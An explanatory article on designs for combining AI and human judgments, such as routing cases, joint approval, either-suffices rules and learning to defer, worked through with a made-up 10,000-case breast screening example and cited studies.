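# Dividing cases between AI and people, or requiring both to agree: the design of hybrid decision systems

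## The basic ways to combine an AI and a person

In a hybrid decision system, an AI and a person both help decide a stream of similar cases. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and online platforms all run such systems. The decision is usually a yes or a no, such as whether to recall a patient or release a defendant. The AI has typically learned from past cases and gives each new one a score, often the probability that the right answer is yes. How well the system decides depends on how good the AI and the person are, and on the rule that turns their verdicts into a single outcome.

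A breast cancer screening programme invites women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) examines it and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Each examination of one case by one person is a *reading*, the unit in which programmes measure human work. Suppose the programme adds an AI that analyses the same image, and for one woman the AI's verdict is "recall", while a radiologist working without the AI would find nothing wrong. Whether the programme recalls her depends on which of five designs it uses.

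In a *split design*, either the AI or a person decides each case alone. A *routing rule* assigns the cases, often with a threshold on the AI's confidence, so that the AI decides the cases above the threshold and the radiologist decides the rest. This woman is recalled if her image stays with the AI, but not if it goes to the radiologist. Either way, nobody learns that the two would have disagreed. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid systems, calls the component that assigns the cases an "orchestrator".

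In a *joint-approval design*, a given outcome takes effect only if both the AI and a person support it. If a recall requires joint approval, either the AI or the radiologist can block it. In this case the radiologist does not support a recall, so the woman goes home.

Under an *either-suffices rule*, one vote is enough. The AI's verdict gets the woman a recall, whatever the radiologist makes of the image.

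In a *tie-break design*, the AI and the radiologist judge each case independently. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, as they do here, a third judge decides, for instance a second radiologist. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied the version with a second person as tie-breaker, and point out that at least one person has approved every final decision. They consider mammography a natural place for it, since European Union guidelines already recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently.

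In an *advice design*, the radiologist sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision. She may look again, notice a faint shadow and recall the woman after all. Or she may stick to her view against the AI's recommendation, which is called an *override*.

When the AI and the radiologist agree, the choice of design hardly matters. The designs come apart over disagreements:

| Design | AI for recall, radiologist against | Radiologist for recall, AI against |
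| --- | --- | --- |
| Split | Recall only if the AI has the case | Recall only if the radiologist has the case |
| Joint approval (of recalls) | No recall | No recall |
| Either suffices | Recall | Recall |
| Tie-break | A second radiologist decides | A second radiologist decides |
| Advice | The radiologist decides, knowing the AI's verdict | The radiologist decides, knowing the AI's verdict |

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call the advice design the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside human experts. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) sorted studies of human-AI teams into types, and the largest cluster (18 studies, 34% of the total) pairs one AI assistant with one person who alone may make the final decision. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, found the pattern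 "AI outputs, human decides" in 13 of 15 trials. They chose those trials for their variety, so the figure doesn't show how common the pattern is among trials in general, but it is telling that nearly all of them still followed it.

The advice design and joint approval are easy to confuse because an AI and a person look at the same case in both, but the AI's output has formal force only under joint approval. A radiologist with an AI adviser can recall a woman or send her home, whatever the AI recommends. Under joint approval of recalls, the radiologist can stop a recall that the AI recommends but cannot order one that it doesn't. In the advice design, the radiologist's opinion is also no longer strictly her own, since she has seen the AI's answer and it may have shaped her view.

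The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to several of these arrangements. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it means that a person carries out the task in place of the AI, which is one branch of a split design. Woolley and colleagues use it for a person who decides after seeing the AI's output, or who looks at that output after reaching a first view. An organisation that promises a human in the loop therefore reveals little about its design unless it also says who can overrule whom. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* also describes systems that mix designs, where the AI settles some cases alone, a person settles others alone, and a person revises the AI's output in the rest.

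### Two meanings of "or"

The word "or" can describe two different designs. In the split design, "the AI or a person decides" means that each case goes to one of them and gets one verdict. Under the either-suffices rule, "the woman is recalled if the AI or a person recommends it" uses the logical "or". Both judge the same case, and a recommendation from either is enough for a recall.

Compared with having the AI or the radiologist decide every case alone, an either-suffices rule can only add recalls, because it keeps all the recalls that judge would have made and adds the other's. A split design can raise or lower the total, because it takes the AI's recalls from one group of cases and the radiologist's from the other.

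Medical statisticians have long had names for the ways to combine two tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes an "OR" rule, nicknamed "believe the positive", and an "AND" rule, nicknamed "believe the negative". The verdict named in each nickname wins when the tests conflict. A third rule, "believe the extreme", uses the second test only on people for whom the first gave an unclear result. This closely resembles the split design, where a clear first result stands and an unclear one passes the decision to somebody else.

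Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make the same distinction within AI research. Computer scientists have mostly studied "deferral", in which the AI hands some cases to a person and only one of them makes the final judgment. The paper instead examines rules that combine two judgments on the same case. Under the joint-approval rule, which it calls "diagnostic skepticism", the final verdict is positive if and only if the human and the algorithm both give a positive verdict. Under the either-suffices rule, or "diagnostic alertness", one positive verdict is enough.

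An "and" rule is incomplete unless it specifies which outcome needs both votes, because requiring both votes for one outcome lets either vote alone produce the other. If the AI and the person must both vote to recall a woman, a single vote against recall sends her home. Likewise, if a benefits office lets a refusal stand only when the AI and a caseworker both back it, either of them can grant the benefit. It usually makes sense to require agreement for the outcome that does more harm when it is wrong.

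### Misses, false alarms and confidence

A case is positive if the thing the system looks for, such as a cancer, is really there, and negative if it isn't. A *miss* is a positive case judged negative, and a *false alarm* is a negative case judged positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases judged positive, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases judged negative.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. When women with an estimated probability of at least 10% were classed as high risk, the model caught 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20, a sensitivity of 95%. It correctly classed 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours as low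 risk and raised a false alarm on the other 164, a specificity of 64%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more malignant tumours.

Sensitivity and specificity describe an AI's verdicts, while calibration describes the probabilities behind them. An AI is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often cases turn out positive, so that 70% of the cases it scores at 70% are positive. Van Calster and colleagues counted 23% more malignant tumours than the ovarian model's probabilities added up to, so the model underestimated these women's risk overall. An AI can rank cases correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated. Dividing all its probabilities by 100, for example, would preserve the ranking but make a woman at very high risk appear safe. Calibration matters most in a split design whose routing rule uses the AI's stated confidence without adjusting it.

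When a design collects two verdicts on one case, its performance depends heavily on whether the AI and the person err on the same cases. They have *independent errors* if, once the true answer is fixed, knowing that one of them erred doesn't change the probability that the other did. A radiologist who misses one cancer in five would then miss one in five of the cancers that the AI caught and one in five of those it missed. If their errors are positively dependent, she misses a larger share of the cancers that the AI missed, which is where she is most needed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this dependence as a change in sensitivity, with the second test's sensitivity rising among people who were positive on the first test and falling among those who were negative.

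Keeping the radiologist from seeing the AI's verdict removes only one source of dependence, because a tumour hidden in dense tissue is hard for both of them to see. Fanshawe and colleagues call independence a strong assumption. It is best treated as a convenient starting point for calculation. Berger and colleagues found that people and machines agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict across six datasets, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfake videos, although none of the people had seen the machine's answer.

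### Ten thousand cases

We can apply any of the designs to a made-up screening programme with 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are positive. The person catches 80% of the positives and the AI catches 85%. Each wrongly flags 10% of the negatives, and their errors are independent.

The AI is sure of 7,000 cases and unsure of 3,000:

| | AI sure | AI unsure | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
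| Positive | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Negative | 6,400 | 2,600 | 9,000 |
| AI's misses | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| AI's false alarms | 260 | 640 | 900 |
| Person's miss rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Person's false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In this example, the AI makes fewer errors when its confidence is high. It misses about 7% of the positives and flags 4% of the negatives in those cases, compared with 28% and 25% when its confidence is low. The example assumes that the person's error rates are the same in both groups, which is generous because images that are hard for an AI may well be hard for people too.

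### Why accuracy cannot rank the designs

Comparing designs by *accuracy*, the share of all cases judged correctly, can be misleading because a programme that never finds a cancer can score highest. In the made-up programme, the person working alone makes 200 misses and 900 false alarms, which is 1,100 errors and an accuracy of 89%. The AI alone makes 1,050 errors, for an accuracy of 89.5%. A programme that recalled nobody would miss all 1,000 cancers but make no other errors, so its accuracy would be 90%. *Should Artificial Intelligence Play a Durable Role in Biomedical Research and Practice?* gives the same warning about a test population that is 90% healthy.

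Accuracy goes astray because it counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each. Written out,

accuracy = (share of positives × sensitivity) + (share of negatives × specificity).

When one woman in ten is positive, a percentage point of specificity adds nine times as much to accuracy as a percentage point of sensitivity, because there are nine times as many healthy women. The share of positives can therefore determine which combination rule looks best. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both the AI and the person to call a case positive may beat the person alone when positives are rare, while accepting a positive call from either may beat the AI alone when positives are common.

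Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that in criminal sentencing, to maximise accuracy is to treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal and ethical traditions do not. The habit is widespread all the same. They had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three. (The exception was the conference on health.)

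The remedy is to put a price on each error and add up:

total cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm).

Harm here includes financial cost, pain and lost years of life. The relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines when a calibrated AI should flag a case. If a case is positive with probability *p*, letting it go causes an average harm of *p* × (harm of a miss), and flagging it causes an average harm of (1 − *p*) × (harm of a false alarm). Flagging is therefore less harmful when *p* exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. Setting the ovarian model's threshold at 10% amounts to judging a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, and counting a false alarm as one unit, the total harm in the made-up programme is 9,000 units if nobody is recalled, 2,700 if the person decides alone and 2,250 if the AI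 decides alone.

In that comparison, the AI does better than the person however the two kinds of error are weighed, because it has fewer misses and the same number of false alarms. Most choices between designs do depend on the weighing. If one design avoids 200 misses that another makes but raises 500 more false alarms, it is better only if a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For the ovarian model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced reasonable thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold treats a miss as 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, while a 40% threshold treats it as 1.5 times as harmful, so two competent doctors could agree on the error counts for both designs and still choose differently.

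## Sending each case to the AI or to a person

Once designers have put a value on the harm from each kind of error, a split design can decide case by case whether to involve a person. The AI scores every case, and a person sees only those where the harm she is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of her time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give content moderation on Facebook and other platforms as an example. An algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest.

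### From a score to a decision

The AI first scores the case, and the system calibrates the score against past cases with known answers. If 12% of past cases that scored around 0.3 were positive, the system gives a new case with that score a 12% probability of being positive. The routing rule then compares the expected harm if the AI decides with the expected harm if a person does. Depending on the result, either the AI's verdict takes effect at once or the case joins a queue for a person.

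For a case that is positive with probability *p*, the two amounts are:

AI's expected harm = the smaller of *p* × (harm of a miss) and (1 − *p*) × (harm of a false alarm)

person's expected harm = *p* × (her miss rate) × (harm of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × (her false-alarm rate) × (harm of a false alarm)

The AI's figure is the smaller of two because the AI gives whichever verdict does less harm on average. The case should go to the person when

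AI's expected harm − person's expected harm > cost of a reading.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) likewise defines the penalty for consulting an expert as a penalty for the expert's errors plus a fixed amount.

The radiologist in the made-up programme misses 20% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives. Suppose that these rates hold for every image, and that a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, a miss as nine, and a reading as 0.1.

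| Probability of cancer | AI's verdict | AI's expected harm | Person's expected harm | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Clear | 0.09 | 0.12 | AI |
| 5% | Clear | 0.45 | 0.19 | Person |
| 20% | Recall | 0.80 | 0.44 | Person |
| 50% | Recall | 0.50 | 0.95 | AI |
| 90% | Recall | 0.10 | 1.63 | AI |

With these prices, the radiologist should read the images for which the probability of cancer is between about 3% and 30%. The AI clears the women below that band and recalls those above it. A reading saves the most, 0.63 units, at 10%, where the AI's verdict switches from "clear" to "recall". If a reading cost more than that, she should read no images.

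In the 50% row, the AI is as unsure of the answer as it can be, but it should still decide the case itself. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a woman with an even chance of cancer should be called back for more tests, and a radiologist who misses one cancer in five would sometimes send her home.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a rule with two thresholds. The model answers "no" if its score is below the lower threshold and "yes" if it is above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. An organisation can add the thresholds to an existing model without retraining it.

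### The split on ten thousand cases

The made-up programme can use an even simpler rule. The AI decides the 7,000 cases it classifies with high confidence, and the radiologist reads the other 3,000. The AI misses 40 positives and raises 260 false alarms on its share. The radiologist's share contains 400 positives and 2,600 negatives, so she misses 80 positives and raises 260 false alarms. The total is 120 misses and 520 false alarms.

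| | Misses | False alarms | Readings | Harm, if a miss counts nine times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 200 | 900 | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| AI alone | 150 | 900 | 0 | 2,250 |
| Split | 120 | 520 | 3,000 | 1,600 |

The split makes fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either the AI or the radiologist alone, and it needs less than a third of the readings she would do alone. Compared with the AI alone, it prevents 650 units of harm with 3,000 readings, so it is worthwhile if a reading costs the equivalent of less than about 0.22 units of harm. Giving the radiologist the other 7,000 images would be a mistake even if her time were free, because she would make 120 misses and 640 false alarms on them, compared with 40 and 260 for the AI.

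### Why the AI's uncertainty is not enough

This result depends on the radiologist doing no worse on the images that are hard for the AI. An AI's uncertainty indicates how likely it is to be wrong, but routing also depends on how likely the person is to be wrong on the same case.

Madras and colleagues illustrate this with melanoma, a skin cancer. Some melanomas have no pigment, and a model may learn that its predictions for them are unreliable. It should still decide these cases itself if the doctor is even worse at recognising them. A case on which the model is fairly confident should go to the doctor if the doctor knows that illness especially well.

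Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, put the same idea to work on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these to find diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and to decide who needs a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and a discussion among doctors had settled the reference answer. Raghu and colleagues could therefore estimate, photograph by photograph, how likely a doctor was to err and how likely the AI was. Their score for routing is the difference:

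triage score = (doctor's probability of error) − (AI's probability of error).

The AI takes the photographs with the highest scores. Nobody knows the true probability that the doctors or the AI will make an error on a new patient, so the team trained two extra neural networks to predict these probabilities, one for the doctors and one for the AI.

The AI beat the doctors on average, with an error rate of about 4% against 5.5%, but the doctors were the safer choice on about 5% of the photographs. The best split lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The team also tried routing by the AI's uncertainty alone, measured as *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the AI's probability that the patient needs a specialist. That also beat both the doctors and the AI, but by less. Sorting by uncertainty isolated a group of 35% of the photographs on which the AI made no errors, while sorting by the difference isolated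 an error-free group of 44%. Even someone who considers an AI's error far worse than a doctor's would have reason to automate such a group.

The improvement came partly from better routing and partly from extra readings of the harder photographs. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' readings constant, so every photograph that the AI took over freed a doctor to give a second or third opinion on a harder one. A programme that used the split to reduce the number of readings would gain less accuracy. Better predictions could improve the results considerably, since sorting the photographs by their true differences in error did much better than sorting by the predicted ones.

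### Learning to defer

The older approach, *selective prediction*, lets an AI abstain when its confidence is too low. Computer scientists have studied the trade-off between abstentions and errors since C. K. Chow's work around 1970. The standard version assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, which makes sense if whoever or whatever decides the case instead is equally reliable every time. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's decision on that case, and named the result *learning to defer*. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every case. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, because data on real decisions were hard to get.

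Mozannar and Sontag worked out the best possible rule when all errors count equally. The system should defer when

(AI's probability for its most likely answer) ≤ (probability that the expert is right on this case).

An organisation could estimate the two sides separately and compare them. This would work with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but it can fail with a limited one. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert judges perfectly, and a model that can only separate positives from negatives with a straight line. Training the model alone produces a compromise line that suits neither group. If the model is trained together with the router, it can fit the smaller group well while the router sends the larger group to the expert. The model may then do badly on the larger group, which doesn't matter as long as it never receives those cases.

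To train the two together, they treat "defer" as one more answer that the model can give, alongside "positive" and "negative". If *q* is the probability that the model assigns to each option, the quantity to minimise on each training case is

−log *q*(correct answer) − *e* × log *q*(defer),

where *e* is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if she got it wrong. The first term rewards the model for finding the right answer. The second rewards deferral, but only on cases like those where the expert succeeded. The method needs a record of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers, which many organisations don't have.

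The idea has since grown into a field. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues selected 63 papers on learning to defer for their survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*. In one branch of the field, which includes *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the router also selects among several experts.

Other recent work considers routing parts of a case instead of the whole case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divide the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scores all ten, and people judge only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about an aspect is how much her judgment varies in ways that the AI's score fails to predict, multiplied by how strongly that unpredicted part predicts the final decision. She can add little if the AI always scores one point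 too high, because a formula can subtract the point, but she can add a lot if the AI gives nearly every paper the same score, because those scores predict little of the variation in her judgment.

Tan and colleagues predicted reviewers' overall scores for up to 3,408 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Predictions that used human judgments on three aspects were almost as accurate as those that used all ten. This result probably makes the approach look better than it is, because nobody had collected judgments by aspect and the researchers had a language model extract them from the published reviews.

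### When the person decides what to hand over

In all these systems, the AI or a separate router assigns the cases. But someone who uses an AI agent to book flights or answer emails chooses herself when to hand a task over. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) ask how to build a delegate for such a person, meaning an AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choice.

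The person can't see everything that bears on a case, so she sorts cases into categories and treats all cases in a category alike. A traveller, for example, knows whether a trip is for business or pleasure, but not how ticket prices will change. She compares the AI's average performance in each category with her own, then hands over every case in it or none. Suppose she books all business trips herself because they depend on her employer's rules and her schedule. Any effort spent making the AI tolerable at business trips is then wasted, so the designer should optimise it for personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business trips.

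Greenwood and colleagues prove that, as a teammate, the best delegate can outperform the best stand-alone AI by an arbitrarily large margin. Finding the best delegate is difficult because its design affects which categories people hand over, and those categories in turn determine which design is best. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. It becomes manageable when the person or the AI observes only a few features of each case. A designer can also release an agent, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses and repeat. This process settles on a design that is often good but not always the best. These results come from mathematics and simulation, and they assume that the user knows exactly how good the AI is in each category, whereas real users have to guess.

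### Routers that cannot find the errors

A split design improves on the better of its two judges only if the router can tell when the weaker judge is right and the better one is wrong. Recent experiments suggest this is harder than the theory implies. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave people and AI models 3,957 items from tasks such as recognising an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect router would have reached 78%. The team tried 260 set-ups with different datasets, measures of confidence and pairings of people with models. Even the best routing rule for each set-up, chosen after the results were known, averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single judge.

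Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, far too small to distinguish from chance with their sample. Sending cases to people had less room to help, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Some of their rules also used the person's stated confidence, which is available only after a programme has paid for that person's reading.

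Calibration doesn't solve this problem. An AI that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Shi and colleagues found that recalibration brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy but didn't necessarily make it better at separating correct answers from errors. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI's confidence separated correct answers from errors no better than chance on the three datasets about deception.

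The errors that go uncaught are those the AI makes with high confidence. In the made-up programme, the AI misses 40 cancers among the images it is sure of. The radiologist would have caught 32 of them, but she never sees those images. This is especially worrying where the AI alone clears low-risk images, because further tests soon correct a mistaken recall, but a woman sent home by mistake may hear nothing until she has symptoms. A programme can estimate how often this happens by having a person read a random sample of the AI's confident cases, though this gives back some of the readings it had saved. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns of systems that defer too rarely when the model is unreliable, and advises organisations to check deferral rates for this problem before relying on such systems.

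### When the cases or the people change

A routing rule uses probabilities estimated from past cases. Suppose a clinic buys a new X-ray machine, and 5% of the images to which the AI gives a 1% probability of cancer now show one. At 5%, having a person read the image would save more than it costs, as the earlier table shows. But the rule still uses the 1% figure, so it leaves these images to the AI, which clears them. Punzi and colleagues note that such shifts are frequent in practice, with causes as ordinary as the change of season. Theoretical work mostly leaves them out. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for instance, compares routing policies on a fixed mix of cases and states that changes in the experts' behaviour or availability would require a different model.

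Sending people only some of the cases may change how well they perform. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) points out that much of the basic research on selective prediction ignores this. A radiologist who reads only the 3,000 difficult images might concentrate harder, or she might tire sooner. We can't predict which by looking at her results from when she read every image.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

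If the radiologist's miss rate on the 3,000 unsure cases rose from 20% to 30% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%, she would make 120 misses and 650 false alarms. The AI makes 110 misses and 640 false alarms on the same cases, so the programme would pay for 3,000 readings and get a slightly worse result than with the AI alone.

Xu and colleagues found something similar. On the items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working without help. The participants were lay people recruited online, and some questions were doctorate-level, so specialists might have done better.

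Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, studied cases near an AI's threshold. They asked people online to describe their most important plan for the coming week, and told some of them to pass off another participant's plan as their own. A model trained on 1,313 of these statements, using counts of different kinds of words, classified the rest as true or false with 69% accuracy. People who read the same statements without the model's help were right half the time.

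On the 180 statements that the model scored between 40% and 60%, it was right 62% of the time and unaided people were right 53% of the time. On the 27 statements in the narrowest band, from 48% to 52%, both did about as well as chance. The samples are small and the margins of error overlap, but a router is useful only if people are clearly better on such cases, and these results show no sign of that.

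These judges were guessing on the easy statements as well, so the study can't show that skilled people would fail on the doubtful ones. It does show that people don't become useful simply because the AI is unsure. Other participants, who saw the model's score and could change it freely, were right 51% of the time. They caught 25% of the lies, compared with 76% for the model alone, apparently because people tend to believe what they read. When Kleinberg and Verschuere let participants move the score by at most ten points out of a hundred, accuracy was 67%, close to the model's own. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* reports an experiment with a much better model, which was right 90% of the time, but people who worked with it were right 76% of the time.

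### Unequal routing

A router can send some groups of people to a human judge more often than others without anyone planning it. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined this for models that predict how pupils will answer maths questions and abstain on about a fifth of them. Abstention rates were nearly equal by gender, at 19% to 22%, but they were higher for older pupils, at 22–29% in Years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in Years 5 to 8. The paper attributes the age difference to older pupils getting harder questions.

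Unequal routing need not be unfair. In the made-up programme, a woman with cancer runs a 7% risk of a miss if her image stays with the AI and a 20% risk if it goes to the radiologist. The second woman is still better off with the radiologist, because the AI would have missed 28% of the cancers in her group. Routing does harm when it sends a group to the judge who serves it worse. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. A router based only on the AI's uncertainty can defer more often on them instead, because an AI trained on few examples from a minority may be unsure about the same people whom the doctor treats badly.

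To detect this, an organisation needs error rates for both the AI and its staff, broken down by group and measured on the cases each actually handles. Researchers rarely measure both error rates together. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing benchmarks for medical imaging test either fairness or cooperation between AI and doctors, and none tests whether deferral is fair.

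## Requiring the AI and a person to agree

In a split design, nobody checks the cases that the AI decides alone. Joint approval adds a check against wrongful approvals but makes wrongful rejections more common. The size of each effect depends on how often the AI and the person each err and how often they both err on the same case.

### Multiplying the error rates

Suppose the made-up programme recalls a woman only if both the AI and the radiologist vote for it. The AI catches 85% of the cancers. If their errors are independent, the radiologist catches 80% of those, so 68% of the women with cancer get both votes. The AI wrongly flags 10% of the healthy women and the radiologist wrongly flags 10% of those, which leaves 1%. In general,

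joint sensitivity = (AI's sensitivity) × (person's sensitivity)

joint false-alarm rate = (AI's false-alarm rate) × (person's false-alarm rate).

With 1,000 positive and 9,000 negative cases, this gives 320 misses and 90 false alarms.

Under an either-suffices rule, the miss rates multiply instead, because a cancer goes unnoticed only if both judges miss it. This happens to 15% × 20% = 3% of the cancers. The specificities also multiply, because a healthy woman avoids a recall only if both judges clear her. Both clear 90% × 90% = 81% of the healthy women, and the programme recalls the other 19%. This gives 30 misses and 1,710 false alarms.

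| | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Harm, if a miss counts nine times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | 2,700 |
| AI alone | 150 | 900 | 1,050 | 2,250 |
| Joint approval | 320 | 90 | 410 | 2,970 |
| Either suffices | 30 | 1,710 | 1,740 | 1,980 |
| Split | 120 | 520 | 640 | 1,600 |

Joint approval makes the fewest errors, deciding 95.9% of cases correctly, but it does the most harm because most of its errors are missed cancers.

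Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the same formulas for pairs of medical tests. Two yes-or-no results have four possible combinations, and a rule must give a verdict for each, so there are 16 possible rules. If both tests are better than guessing, only three rules are worth considering: "and", "or", and one of the two tests alone. For any other rule, one of these three does better on one kind of error without doing worse on the other.

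In the made-up programme, the third candidate is the AI alone, since it misses fewer cancers than the radiologist and raises no more false alarms. Joint approval is best if a miss is less than about 4.8 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI alone if it is between 4.8 and 6.8 times as bad, and the either-suffices rule above that. The clinicians whom Van Calster and colleagues consulted about ovarian tumours considered ratios from 1.5 to 19 reasonable, so their ratios could justify any of the three options.

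The split does better than all three for ratios between about 2 and 13. It has an advantage because it uses the AI's confidence, while the other rules use only its yes-or-no answer.

### When both err on the same cases

These figures assume independent errors. To drop that assumption, we need the *covariance* of the errors, which Shi and colleagues call "excess joint error":

covariance = (share of cases on which both err) − (AI's error rate) × (person's error rate).

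It has one value for the positive cases and another for the negative ones. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas that amount to adding the covariance to each product:

joint sensitivity = (product of the sensitivities) + (covariance among positives)

joint false-alarm rate = (product of the false-alarm rates) + (covariance among negatives)

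either-suffices miss rate = (product of the miss rates) + (covariance among positives)

either-suffices specificity = (product of the specificities) + (covariance among negatives).

Covariances are hard to interpret because their possible size depends on the error rates. A *correlation* rescales them so that 0 means no linked errors and 1 means that the two judges always err together. If the judges' error rates are *a* and *b*, then

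covariance = correlation × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

With a correlation of 0.3 in both classes, the covariance is about 0.043 among the women with cancer and 0.027 among the healthy women.

| | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.3 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint approval | 320 | 277 | 90 | 333 |
| Either suffices | 30 | 73 | 1,710 | 1,467 |

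When errors are correlated, false alarms under joint approval almost quadruple, because the second vote prevents only 567 of the AI's 900 false alarms, compared with 810 when errors are independent. Misses under the either-suffices rule more than double. Each rule prevents fewer of the errors it was meant to prevent, but more of the other kind. If each miss counts as nine units of harm, the correlation reduces total harm under joint approval from 2,970 to 2,826, because it removes 43 misses.

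Many organisations know how often their AI and their staff each err, but not how often both err on the same case. Böttcher and colleagues point out that the separate error rates still set limits on the combined ones. Those limits are very wide in the made-up programme, where joint approval could produce from 0 to 900 false alarms and from 200 to 350 misses. To know what an "and" rule will do, a programme has to run both judges on the same cases and count the resulting errors.

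Some of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for both judges, like the tumours in dense tissue. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cancers are hard to see. The radiologist misses 60% of these and the AI misses 50%, while on the other 800 they miss 10% and 6.25%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 15%, and their errors are independent within each group. But both miss 65 of the cancers, compared with 30 if their errors were independent across all 1,000. The correlation between their errors is about 0.25.

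Fanshawe and colleagues analyse Oxford data on 1,309 patients who took the same test for blood in the stool twice. Ten of them had bowel cancer. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 63 tested positive both times, whereas independent errors would have produced about 11 such cases. The first test caught nine of the ten cancers, and the second missed the same one. Ten cancers are too few to say much about sensitivity, but the false positives show that a second opinion from the same source adds little.

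A person and an AI usually share fewer mistakes than two AIs do. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 lay people and four AI models on the kinds of photographs submitted in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars or spoiled food. The set contained 200 real photographs and 1,200 AI-generated ones. The correlation between models' and people's correct answers was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, about four times as many as if their errors had been independent. A second AI is therefore a poor substitute for a person for catching the first one's mistakes.

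Requiring a second judge to agree is useful only if the first judge makes the error that the requirement is meant to prevent. None of the four models called a real photograph fake, so a court that rejected photographs only when both a model and a person judged them fake would have no fewer false alarms than if it relied on the model alone. It would also let through more fakes, because the people missed about a third of them.

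### What happens when they disagree

If their errors are independent, the AI and the radiologist disagree on 1,910 of the 10,000 cases. Joint approval and the either-suffices rule differ only in their default, which is the outcome when the two disagree.

Requiring the AI and a person to agree doesn't specify what happens when they disagree. Suppose two benefits offices each investigate 10,000 people for fraud, of whom 1,000 are guilty. Each office uses an AI and a caseworker with the same error rates as before. The first office punishes people only if both find fraud. It punishes 90 innocent people and lets 320 guilty ones go. The second office clears people only if both find nothing wrong. It lets only 30 guilty people go but punishes 1,710 innocent ones.

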